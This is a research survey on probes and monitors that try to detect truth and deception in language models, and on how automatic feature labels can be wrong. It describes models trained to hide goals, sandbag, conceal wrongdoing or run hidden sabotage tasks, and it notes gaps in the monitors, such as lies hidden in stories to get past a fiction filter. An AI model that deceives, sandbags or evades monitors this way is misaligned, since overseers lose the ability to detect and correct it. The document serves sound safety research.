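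The most important warning is that a probe can score almost perfectly on several of these tests and still fail another. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on the original responses, on likelihood and on persona belief, and 0.990 on compliance. Under the shared persona prompt it scored 0.171, which means it usually ranked true answers below false ones. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain.

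This probe might detect whether a character is being sincere when they give an answer, but nobody has tested this. A flat-earther who says that the Earth is round is lying in that sense. The Nora test might miss insincerity because its prompt explicitly allows Nora to give an answer she doesn't believe.

### Truth and the expected answer

Accurate data can leave the same ambiguity. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which the prompt states a secret, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite answer.

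Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the true value and the answer the game requires are always the same. As with the male professors and female nurses, the researcher can't tell from the labels which of the two the probe has learned. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite, so if the probe's AUROC for truth is $A$, its AUROC for the required answer is $1 - A$.

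Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it gave rivals a false answer in every evaluated trial. In conversations with rivals, probes trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth and an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer. Probes trained on both allies and rivals recovered the true value perfectly from the same activations, so the low score for truth doesn't show that the model had learned to hide it. The second group of probes had about twice as much training data, and Jayabahu didn't compare equal amounts, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the truth from the required answer in training.

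The formula for negated statements also describes this case if $p$ is +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. Jayabahu notes that the user's role here is analogous to the polarity of a statement. A probe trained only on allies mixes $t_G$ and $t_P$, and it is inverted for rivals if the part that depends on the role is stronger. The mixture doesn't always cause an inversion. Two models learned to give every rival the same answer, regardless of the secret, and their ally-trained probes still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

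Even when an experiment separates truth from the required answer, a probe that reads the activations just before a model answers "0" or "1" may detect the digit the model is about to produce. To rule this out, Jayabahu had the model answer with letters whose meanings changed at random from trial to trial. In one trial L might mean 0 and K might mean 1, and another trial might use the reverse code or different letters. A probe can't succeed across these trials by detecting a particular letter. In one model, Mistral-7B, separate probes recovered which letter the game required (0.975) and the true value (1.000).

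Retraining a probe can also make a model appear to change. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals and trained a new probe on the conversations with allies from each variant. On conversations with rivals, the new probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while those of a single probe, trained on another variant and kept fixed, ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For one variant, both probes classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the same rival conversations the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. Comparing the scores of newly trained probes therefore can't show whether the model's representation of truth has changed.

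Even the probes trained on both roles may not represent truth in general. The prompt states the secret, so a direction for "the value the prompt stated" would fit the task just as well as a direction for truth. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. A new probe trained on that version was at chance up to layer 16 of an instructed Gemma-2-9B and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence that it wasn't simply detecting a copy of the prompt's text. But when Jayabahu applied probes trained on stated values to the harder version in a reward-trained Gemma, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282.

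### Sensitivity to context

A truth probe's output can reasonably depend on context to some extent. For example, "The children are wet" becomes more plausible after "Four children are playing in some water." In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether probes respond to such premises and ignore irrelevant ones, using two Llama 2 models and OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

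The probes responded to relevant premises, even when their training data contained none. On school science questions, one such probe in the smaller Llama 2 gave the tested answers an average probability of 0.50 without a premise. Supporting premises raised this to 0.78, and contradicting premises lowered it to 0.24.

But the probes also responded to premises that should have made no difference. Schouten and colleagues replaced the relevant premise with an unrelated one or with random characters. For probes trained without premises in that model, the replacement moved the score on average 0.7 to 1.2 times as far as the relevant premise did. Including premises in the training data reduced this to 0.4 to 0.8. The ratio is inflated when a probe barely responds to relevant premises, but the better probes still moved about half as far for irrelevant text as for relevant premises.

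Another concept similar to truth is what the surrounding text claims is true. Schouten and colleagues labelled some premises as incorrect to test whether probe scores followed the label or the model's own assessment. In OLMo's later layers, the instruction-tuned version was considerably more sensitive to the label than the base version. A truth probe on an instruction-tuned model may give a false statement a high score because an earlier sentence supports it.

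The directions appear to affect the model's conclusions. When Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations for a premise towards falsity, the scores for conclusions that followed from it fell by at most about ten percentage points. This is evidence of use in Harding's sense, but the direction could have the same effect if it represented what the text asserts rather than what is true.

The position of a lie also affects how well probes generalise. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes generalised well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding the same key phrase to the end of every conversation helped significantly. Like the end-of-turn marker, a fixed phrase gives researchers a consistent place to read the activations,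 so some failures may reflect where they take the reading.

### Common belief remains untested

None of these experiments separates truth from common belief. Their questions cover topics most people today are right about, such as the locations of cities, simple sums and the shape of the Earth. Changing the beliefs of the fictional Nora doesn't change what most people believe. The likelihood test doesn't help either, because it reverses the probability of an answer within one conversation but doesn't change how often the claim appears in the training text. Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a model's own beliefs from commonly held ones.

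A dataset's labels can be biased towards common belief. Levinstein and Herrmann found that one dataset of scientific facts includes the statement that humans have five senses, which many people believe but which isn't unambiguously true. If the statement is labelled "true", a probe that tracks common belief would fit the label better than one that tracks the science.

A direct test would need popular falsehoods and little-known truths as well as the usual examples. "Bats are blind" could be one of the popular falsehoods if the model reliably answers that bats can see. But famous misconceptions often appear in texts that correct them, so a probe could learn to recognise well-known myths. The test should therefore also include obscure falsehoods that most people would accept if asked.

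## Do deception probes separate deceiving from fiction, error and talk of deception?

Deception probes usually work well when researchers have told a model to deceive, but they have also flagged stories, correct code and truthful replies. The best results so far come from a large study published in October 2026. Its probes can often distinguish a lie from an honest statement in the same words, but its main experiments don't test fiction or honest mistakes.

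Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. By this definition, a model can make false statements without deceiving anyone, for example when it has its facts wrong or writes a story somebody asked for.

### Ordinary chat as a comparison

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained the best-known deception probe, on Llama 3.3 70B. The probe learned to tell from the model's activations whether a factual statement followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The method ignores the last five tokens of each statement. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) says this keeps the probe from detecting whether the finished statement is true.

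Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on more realistic deception, including a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately did badly on safety tests. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of replies in unrelated chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They cautioned that the probe may partly detect text related to deception.

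Unrelated chats are an easy comparison because few of them resemble deception. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model writes 10,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive and 1,000 are fiction. A probe catches 95% of the deceptive ones and falsely flags 1% of the rest, leaving fiction aside. The table compares two possible false alarm rates on fiction.

| | Responses | Alarms if 1% of fiction triggers the probe | Alarms if 30% does |
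|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Fiction | 1,000 | 10 | 300 |
| Other | 8,900 | 89 | 89 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | | 49% | 20% |

If the chats used to set the threshold contained no fiction, both probes would have the same published result, a recall of 95% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The rarity of deception also limits the share of alarms that are correct. If only 10 of the 10,000 responses were deceptive, about 9% of alarms would be correct even for a probe that gave false alarms on just 1% of the rest.

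### Fiction and role-play

Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the original pair of instructions on Gemma 2 9B and found that it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. They give no rate, so the 30% in the table remains an assumption. They suggest that the probe's direction may not be closely related to strategic deception.

They also cite an earlier experiment on Mistral-7B, a small language model. A detector trained on honest and dishonest statements gave false alarms on stories. It also responded when the model wrote correct code or solved a simple probability problem about marbles. It seemed to respond whenever the model did anything other than recall facts, which includes most of what people ask chatbots to do.

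The experimenter then added pairs of stories and lies to the training data, with the stories labelled as honest. After this, a logistic regression probe no longer flagged stories and still separated facts from lies. The same data didn't fix a difference-of-means probe, or one that used the main direction of variation between the paired texts.

A simplified case shows why the type of probe might matter. Suppose one number in the activations is 1 for facts and 0 for lies and stories, and another is 10 for stories and 0 for facts and lies. A difference-of-means probe trained on equal numbers of fact–lie and story–lie pairs gives the second number ten times the weight of the first. Small variations in how much an ordinary text sounds like a story would then outweigh the difference between facts and lies. Logistic regression can instead give the first number a weight of 1 and the second a weight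 of 0.1, so that facts and stories both score 1 and lies score 0.

This repair may cause the probe to miss lies told in the style of a story. In the simplified case, such a lie would also score 1, so the probe would classify it as honest. The repair was also incomplete on Mistral-7B, where the new probe still gave false alarms on code and reasoning.

Fiction that a user requested is a good hard negative because it clearly isn't an attempt to mislead the user. Role-play is harder to label. Smith and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model told to play a deceptive character is deceiving anyone or just following instructions in a fictional setting. One could instead base the label on whether the listener is likely to end up with a false belief. If a model playing a company's spokesperson tells a real customer that a contaminated medicine is safe, and the customer relies on the answer, the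 harm is the same as if the model weren't playing a part. But the customer in most test scenarios is fictional too, so researchers can reasonably disagree about the label.

### Separate probes for separate kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 of these probes, varying the pair of instructions, the training statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and none of the other factors explained more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the pair of instructions explained 71.0%.

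They conclude that the probes capture the intent to deceive rather than the content of the statements. But the design makes it hard for the content to matter, because each statement appears under both the honest and the dishonest instruction and so can't help predict the label. The percentages also depend on how widely each factor varied. The instructions ranged from telling white lies to forging evidence, whereas the training data always consisted of factual statements. The probes could be responding to intent or, as in Noël's experiments on evaluation prompts, to the wording of an instruction.

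Natarajan and colleagues also wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and overt lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe with the original instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset gave 0.797. This figure is optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose the probes, but luck doesn't explain all of the improvement. The probe that did best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

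The AUROC rose most, from 0.374 to 0.697, on questions that put a model under pressure to deny well-known facts. In one example, the model plays a spokesperson for Boeing and truthfully answers a damaging question about the 737 MAX. The original probe flags this answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies classifies it as honest. The original probe may classify a true answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which fits its failure on the compliance test by von Klinski and colleagues.

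These results support choosing a probe for the kind of deception that matters in a particular setting, but they give less support for naming each probe after its kind. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at about 0.85 on average, so these probes probably detect much the same thing. When the researchers wrote new test scenarios for each of the 16 kinds, the matching probe was among the top three probes for only eight of them.

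Seven other probes, trained on instructions for harmless behaviour such as joking and role-play, formed their own group in the correlations. This suggests that the probes separate deception from harmless behaviour, but a weak correlation between a role-play probe and a deception probe doesn't show how often the deception probe gives false alarms on role-play.

### Detecting the instruction to deceive

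A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions might detect the instruction even when no deception follows. Sachin Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found evidence of this in four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar told the models to answer factual questions honestly or falsely, then trained probes on the last token of each answer. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model.

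But in 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 1.000 when the model had lied and 0.998 when it had told the truth. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the deceptive prompt, though he notes that the model could have intended to deceive and failed.

He then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's, a child's or a robot's, and applied the original probes. On the largest model, the average AUROC fell to 0.485, which is no better than chance. He next trained a new probe on data that included examples in four of the styles, and it averaged 0.983 on the other four.

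Most of the recovery came from a change of layer, although Kumar attributes it to the more varied training data. The failing probe used layer 27 and the repaired one used layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained without the added styles averaged an AUROC of 0.921 on the four test styles, so the added examples account for a rise of only 0.062. They helped most with sarcasm, where the AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.932. In all these tests, the difference between honest and deceptive answers still came from the prompt, so even the repaired probe may be a more robust detector of instructions rather than of deception.

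The probes did much worse when the definition of deception changed. Kumar tested them on MASK, a dataset that counts an answer as deceptive when it contradicts what the model appears to believe. For three of the four model sizes, the AUROC was below 0.22, so the probes usually scored the honest answers as more deceptive than the deceptive ones. Probes trained on MASK had an AUROC of 1.00 on other examples from MASK, but between 0.33 and 0.53 on the questions with instructions.

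Probes can also have trouble detecting deception that no prompt requested. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94 for a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for one on a 70-billion-parameter model, but both figures combine requested and unrequested deception. When the researchers tested the two kinds separately, comparing each deceptive response with a truthful response to the same scenario, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for requested deception but between 0.53 and 0.72 for unrequested deception.

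Part of this drop may come from doubtful labels. In one case, the response labelled deceptive disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful one, and the probe gave them almost equal scores. A probe could separate these two responses only by detecting an intention that had little effect on the text or by responding to something irrelevant.

### Mistakes, reports of lies and different models

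It is difficult to test whether a probe separates lies from honest mistakes, because researchers need to know what the model believes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models neutral questions, then asked again under pressure. A changed answer looked like a lie, but sometimes it was random variation or confusion. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with more information, about 25% of the labels changed.

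Hopkins and colleagues used these examples to train models to answer whether they had lied. This isn't probing, but models trained this way can learn the same shortcuts as probes. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Training on false claims of being unable to do one task helped the models detect similar claims about chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. This suggests that the models had learned what particular kinds of lies look like.

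A monitor that reads only a model's output can also confuse mistakes with deception. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. When a trusted model rated how suspicious another model's answers were, it tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious (the correlation was −0.66), so a model that can't solve a problem would attract suspicion.

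The study also found that a detector can seem to detect deception when it has instead learned to recognise which model wrote a text. A detector trained on embeddings, which are lists of numbers summarising a text, had a recall of 89% when the test mixed texts from different models, but 2% when the deceptive and honest texts came from the same model. It could even separate honest texts by different models. Activation probes avoid this mistake if all their training data comes from one model, but a researcher who compares a model trained to deceive with its original version would need a similar control.

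Models may be less certain about the next word when they lie, so a deception probe could be detecting uncertainty, in which case it would probably flag honest guesses too. Kumar ruled this out by removing the part of the probes' scores that was predictable from uncertainty, which lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. The probes might still flag confident mistakes, because none of his datasets was designed to test for that.

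Talk of deception has received less systematic testing. The detector for Mistral-7B responded while the model described a common misconception and stopped when the model gave the correct facts. The model was honest throughout, since it had labelled the first claim a misconception.

*AgentDecept* (2026) suggests that a probe may be able to detect deception without the deceiver's activations. The researchers had GLM-4.7-Flash process records of tasks that Google's Gemini had carried out, and trained probes on GLM's activations. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. GLM hadn't falsified anything, so the probe must have relied on how GLM represented Gemini's behaviour. This can be useful for checking records, but a similar probe might also respond when a model reads an accurate account of somebody else's fraud.

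### The FIBS study

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, provide the strongest evidence in favour of deception probes. They narrow the target to knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes are false, so they don't have to judge its intent. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. It balances honest and false statements and controls for conversation length and number of messages.

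Much of the dataset uses the four-way design that separates correlated concepts. In these examples, a truthful or deceptive answer comes before a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes" or "No". The reply is a lie if it is "No" after a truthful answer or "Yes" after a deceptive one. A probe therefore can't succeed by detecting only the word "Yes" or only the earlier lie.

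Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four types of probe on FIBS. Two of the types combine information from many tokens and layers. They tested the probes on AI agents that had been told to carry out a hidden task alongside the one the user had requested. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" themselves and compared the probes' scores for the two.

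In two sets of these tasks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, and the best monitors that read the agent's actions had 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a stricter threshold, where 1% of harmless steps raised false alarms. At that threshold, on the largest Qwen model, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than Kimi K3, a large language model used as a monitor.

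This is a harder comparison than unrelated chat because the harmless steps include those an agent took after receiving the instruction but before starting its hidden task. A probe that detected only the instruction would have flagged these steps too. However, the researchers set the 1% threshold on the test data, which somewhat inflates the recall. For the longer tasks, they also had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to avoid false alarms. Someone who doesn't know what an agent might be doing can't tailor the question so closely.

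Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that nobody could identify from the text. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had been trained to pursue it, so only that model was lying. One of their probes separated the two models' denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The conversations had the same structure and didn't include the models' reasoning, so the wording can't explain this result.

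The probe might still be detecting that a goal is familiar from training. Another test model provides some evidence against this. It had been trained to recommend a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt said that the user was an enterprise customer. When asked, it denied having this goal to both enterprise customers and free users. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 with enterprise customers and 0.75 with free users. Familiarity alone should have produced similar scores, though it might explain why the result for free users was still above chance.

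The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models with hidden goals, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for a model trained to underperform at maths. The researchers argue that this last model may not have believed it had a hidden goal when they asked. Once the conversation included an example of it underperforming, the AUROC rose to 0.93. This explanation is plausible, but they looked for it after the probe had failed, and the example may also have provided new clues.

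The probes weren't clearly better than asking each model a question about its honesty and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Hollinsworth and colleagues found that this method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The answer probabilities therefore contained information about whether a model was being honest, even when its most likely answer was a lie.

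FIBS thus tests several things that a probe could confuse with lying, including identical wording, an earlier lie, the answer "Yes" and an instruction that the agent hasn't yet acted on. Its main experiments don't test fiction, honest mistakes or accurate accounts of deception. The follow-up question might help separate fiction from lying, because a model that writes a story at the user's request can honestly say that it did nothing the user hadn't asked for. Researchers could test this by asking that question after stories and comparing the scores with those after real lies.

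The success of these probes also conflicts with the finding by Hopkins and colleagues that more varied training data didn't help. Dataset size may be part of the reason, since their training sets had about 5,000 examples, while the FIBS probes kept improving up to the full training set of about 153,000. But the two studies also used different models, detectors and definitions of lying, which may also explain some of the conflict.

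### Does a monitor need to discriminate?

Someone who only wants to catch dangerous behaviour might accept a probe that confuses it with harmless behaviour. In the example with 10,000 responses, the worse probe produces 484 alarms, 95 of them correct. Checking 484 responses is much less work than checking all of them. Confusion with fiction would hardly matter for an agent that maintains a company's servers, because it rarely writes stories. Kumar also suggests that detecting a deceptive instruction can be useful even if the model answers correctly.

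Raising a probe's threshold to reduce false alarms can greatly lower recall, even when the AUROC is high. For the falsification probe in *AgentDecept*, reducing false alarms on neutral steps from 2% to 1% lowered the share of falsified tasks it caught from 56.8% to 18.9%.

A separate fiction detector could remove most of the false alarms on fiction without changing the threshold. If it recognised 95% of the stories, 15 of the 300 alarms on fiction would remain, and 48% of all alarms would be correct. But anyone who knew about the filter could hide a deceptive response in a story, so the filter would need to be tested on lies written as stories.

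A probe that poorly separates deception from a neighbouring concept can also miss deception when that concept is absent. For example, a probe that relies on an instruction to deceive may fail to detect deception when there is no such instruction. More false alarms wouldn't make up for these misses, because they would occur on other responses.

A perfect deception detector wouldn't catch every dangerous model. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a hostile model that hides its intent with one that has learned to justify its hostility. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B, the probe flagged the first model 100% of the time and the second 0%. It also flagged the original, harmless model 38% of the time. The second model behaved almost as badly as the first, but it may not have been deceiving anyone, in which case not flagging it was correct. A company worried about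 sabotage would also need a detector for hostile behaviour.

Using a probe to clear a model is riskier than using it to flag possible deception, since nobody checks the cases it misses. The probe flagged 94% of the Bird Labs model's false denials to enterprise customers, but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free users the model may take on a persona that doesn't believe it has the hidden goal. If so, the probe could be right not to flag those denials, but an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would wrongly conclude that it had no hidden goal.

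## What goes wrong when the analyst who names a feature also chose the labels?

The researcher who names a feature has usually also defined the concept, collected the examples and chosen the test. If she overlooks a similar concept when collecting the examples, she will probably overlook it again when designing the test, and the feature will pass the test with the wrong name. Automatic labelling removes some of her influence, but its standard score mostly compares texts that activate the feature with unrelated texts, so it can also miss a similar concept.

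### How a wrong name passes every check

Suppose an analyst is looking for a deduction feature in an SAE.

1. She defines deduction as drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true.
2. She collects 500 deductions from logic textbooks and 500 news passages that contain none, and labels all of them correctly. The word "therefore" appears in 98% of the textbook passages and 2% of the news passages.
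3. She searches for the feature that best separates the two groups. The winner has an AUROC of 0.98. It is active, always at the same strength, whenever a passage contains "therefore".
4. She reads the texts that activate it. Nearly all are deductions, so she names the feature "deduction".
5. She tests the name on passages that she had set aside from the same textbooks and news sites. The AUROC is again 0.98.

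Her definition is sensible and her labels are right. The test repeated the comparison from step 2 on passages that weren't used in the search, so it shows that the first result wasn't luck. But deduction and the word occur together in these passages too, so the test can't show which one the feature responds to.

The problem is the analyst's choice of passages, so adding labellers wouldn't help. If ten people labelled those passages independently, they would agree with her, and the feature would get the same score.

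Steering might not reveal a mistaken label either. Raising a feature for "therefore" could make the model write out an argument, which the analyst would take as confirmation of the label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that probes and SAEs are non-identifiable, meaning several answers can fit the data equally well, and that even a correct causal method may recover many explanations of the same behaviour.

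This analyst could still test whether the feature responds to deduction or to the word "therefore" by writing a few deductions without the word. She doesn't, because she thinks of the textbook passages as deductions and hasn't noticed that they all contain "therefore".

### McDermott's warning

AI researchers have long named parts of their programs after what they hope those parts do. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised colleagues for using names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show, and he may mislead "a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

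A programmer who named a loop UNDERSTAND in 1976 had at least written the loop, and a colleague could read the code. Nobody wrote the features of a language model, so most readers know little about a feature except its name. But a feature's name usually rests on some evidence, while the name UNDERSTAND reflected only what the programmer intended the loop to do.

Benchmark names can also mislead. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, points out that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure, such as reading comprehension. When programs scored higher than people on these benchmarks, headlines said that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the benchmarks covered only a narrow version of the skill, and programs could pass many of them with shortcuts. Similarly, if a dataset has "deception" in its title, people will say that a probe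 that does well on it detects deception.

### One name for two things, two names for one

Psychologists have names for two mistakes of this kind. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they have the same name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they are different because they have different names.

The name "deception probe" can lead to the jingle fallacy, which is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs to detect falsehoods told knowingly, whereas Kumar's original probes seemed to detect the instruction to deceive. Someone who chose a probe by its name could easily get the wrong one.

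The opposite mistake is to treat one probe as evidence of two mechanisms. A "truth probe" and a "required-answer probe" trained on the conversations with allies that Jayabahu studied would be the same probe, so two papers could report it under different names and appear to have found separate mechanisms.

Campbell and Fiske's table of correlations can expose both mistakes. A weak correlation between two detectors with the same name suggests a jingle, and a correlation close to 1 between detectors with different names suggests a jangle. But the analyst has to include both detectors in the table, and she may see no reason to do that from their names.

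The vocabulary around the names can cause confusion too. *Represented but misread* (2026), which combines psychology with interpretability, includes tables matching terms across the fields. For instance, psychologists' "practice trials" correspond to machine learning's "few-shot examples", the labelled examples in a prompt. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) warns about "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's term for words that pack several meanings together. One of its examples is "generalization", which can mean success on new examples of the same kind or in a different setting, so a deception probe may generalise in one sense but not the other.

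### When the definition decides the verdict

An analyst's definition of a concept can also determine whether a detector passes. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie when a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat. Another analyst could treat the same answer as requested fiction and use it as a hard negative, in which case a detector that flags it would be raising a false alarm.

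A third analyst might label the flat-earther's answers by the character's own beliefs. This would swap the labels of two answers given under the same persona prompt, so each probe's AUROC would become one minus its original value. On Llama 3.3 70B, with the same probes and activations, the new probe by von Klinski and colleagues would fall from 0.976 to 0.024, and the probe based on "Did you lie?" would rise from 0.328 to 0.672.

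Von Klinski and colleagues chose their definition for safety reasons. They acknowledge that role-played falsehoods aren't clear examples of deception, but argue that users see the same incorrect content whatever the model's reason. This is a good reason to want a detector for such content, but a weaker reason to call the content lies, since it applies equally to honest mistakes.

Their definition doesn't count honest mistakes as lies, but their data can't test that distinction. They kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly, to test whether probes can recover knowledge the model demonstrably has. On these questions, every statement that contradicts the assistant's belief is also false, so a detector of factual errors would get the same score as a detector of contradicted beliefs. The questions they discarded, on which the assistant is sincerely wrong, could distinguish the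 two detectors.

No single definition of lying suits every purpose, so analysts will keep disagreeing about cases like the flat-earther. A dataset is more useful if it labels role-play, honest mistakes and misleading true statements separately, because anyone with a different definition can then recalculate the result.

### How automatic labelling works

An SAE can have millions of features, so researchers usually have language models name them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline called Delphi, which records when each feature is active over 10 million tokens of web text. A language model called the explainer then reads 40 excerpts that activated the feature, each 32 tokens long with the active tokens highlighted, and writes a short description.

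To check the description, a second model, the scorer, receives it together with a mixture of other excerpts. The scorer has to say which of them activated the feature. Paulo and colleagues call this detection. When the two groups of excerpts count equally, the score is

$$\text{detection score} = \tfrac12\,(\text{share of activating texts accepted} + \text{share of non-activating texts rejected}),$$

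and guessing gives 0.5. A related test, fuzzing, highlights tokens in each excerpt and asks the scorer whether the highlighting is correct.

This procedure is better than relying on the analyst from the first example because nobody has to choose a concept beforehand and the excerpts come from a broad collection. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular texts. The rank correlation between these ratings and the scores was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection.

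The same model often both writes a feature's description and scores it. EleutherAI, the research organisation that developed Delphi, used Llama-3 70B for both roles in most of its early experiments. A model that over-interprets excerpts when writing a description may do the same when applying it.

The larger weakness is the choice of non-activating texts. In the early version, detection used 50 texts that activated the feature and 20 random ones that did not. EleutherAI warned that random counterexamples are a weak test of whether a description is too broad. Its example is a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but random texts rarely contain "stop", so the scorer seldom makes a mistake when using that description.

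### "Therefore", labelled "deduction"

The analyst's feature shows how large this effect can be. The feature is active only on "therefore", and its label is "deduction". Suppose that all the activating texts are deductions, that the scorer recognises 96% of deductions with or without the word, and that it accepts 2% of random texts as deductions. The label's detection score against random texts is

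$$\tfrac12\,(0.96 + 0.98) = 0.97.$$

Now replace the random texts with deductions that don't contain "therefore". None of them activates the feature, but the scorer accepts 96% of them, because they really are deductions. The score falls to

$$\tfrac12\,(0.96 + 0.04) = 0.50.$$

The table compares this label with a correct one, on the assumption that the scorer can always find the word.

| Non-activating texts | "Deduction" | "The word 'therefore'" |
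|---|---|---|
| Random texts | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Half random, half deductions without the word | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Deductions without the word | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.97 looks excellent, but with only 20 random texts there is a 67% chance that the scorer accepts none of them, and the test then provides no evidence against the label. The mixed test has a different problem, because readers could take its score of 0.74 to mean that the label fairly describes a noisy feature.

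An automatic explainer given text with "therefore" highlighted 40 times would probably include the word in its description. An analyst is more likely to mislabel a feature that detects phrases as a deduction feature if it responds to many different phrases, as some of the candidates studied by Ma and colleagues did, or if the analyst was looking for deduction from the start.

EleutherAI tried to find harder counterexamples automatically by taking texts that activate features with similar directions. If the SAE had a feature for "hence", the texts that activate it would include deductions without "therefore" and would expose the wrong label. But the SAE may not have such a feature. Similar features are also often active on the same texts, and the method did not fully account for this. Paulo and colleagues still listed the choice of non-activating texts as needing improvement.

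Hard counterexamples don't always help the explainer write a better description. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) showed a model images with and without a concept, asked it to describe the concept, and scored the description by detection. They used synthetic faces, microscope images of tissue and satellite images. In all three collections, descriptions scored lower when the images without the concept were real images chosen for their similarity than when they were chosen at random. They suggest that real images that differ in only one concept are rare.

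Generated images that differed in one concept helped slightly with faces, where the main model's average F1 score was 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for random images. On tissue images, they lowered the score from 68.4% to 60.5%. Glasses are easy to remove from a face, but it is hard to say what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water. These results concern the images used to write a description. Testing a description still requires examples of similar concepts, because without them a more precise description may score little higher than a vaguer one.

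### Checking the labels by hand

Parkhamchuk and Payne examined Delphi's descriptions of the first 50 features in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B and judged that 19 (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the input even though the feature mainly affected what the model wrote next. Three were unclear or too long, and two were factually wrong. One of the wrong descriptions was "short substrings", for a feature that was active on tokens ending in "u".

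The 38% therefore includes more than false names. It would be 32% without the three that were merely hard to read, and 18% if we count only descriptions that were wrong or had the wrong scope. Fifty features from one layer are also a small sample. Parkhamchuk and Payne set the criteria and gave the verdicts themselves, so their check would be stronger if someone else repeated it.

They then asked interpretability experts to describe 27 features. The experts could test prompts and steer the model, but their descriptions averaged a detection score of 58.0%, compared with 85.1% for Delphi's. One expert wrote that a feature was active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This description scored 59%. Delphi's simpler description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%.

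Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' descriptions were more accurate but that the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, had trouble applying the qualifications in them. Some of the experts may have been wrong. But one expert description that had worked in manual tests scored 30.5%, well below chance, which suggests that the scorer misapplied it.

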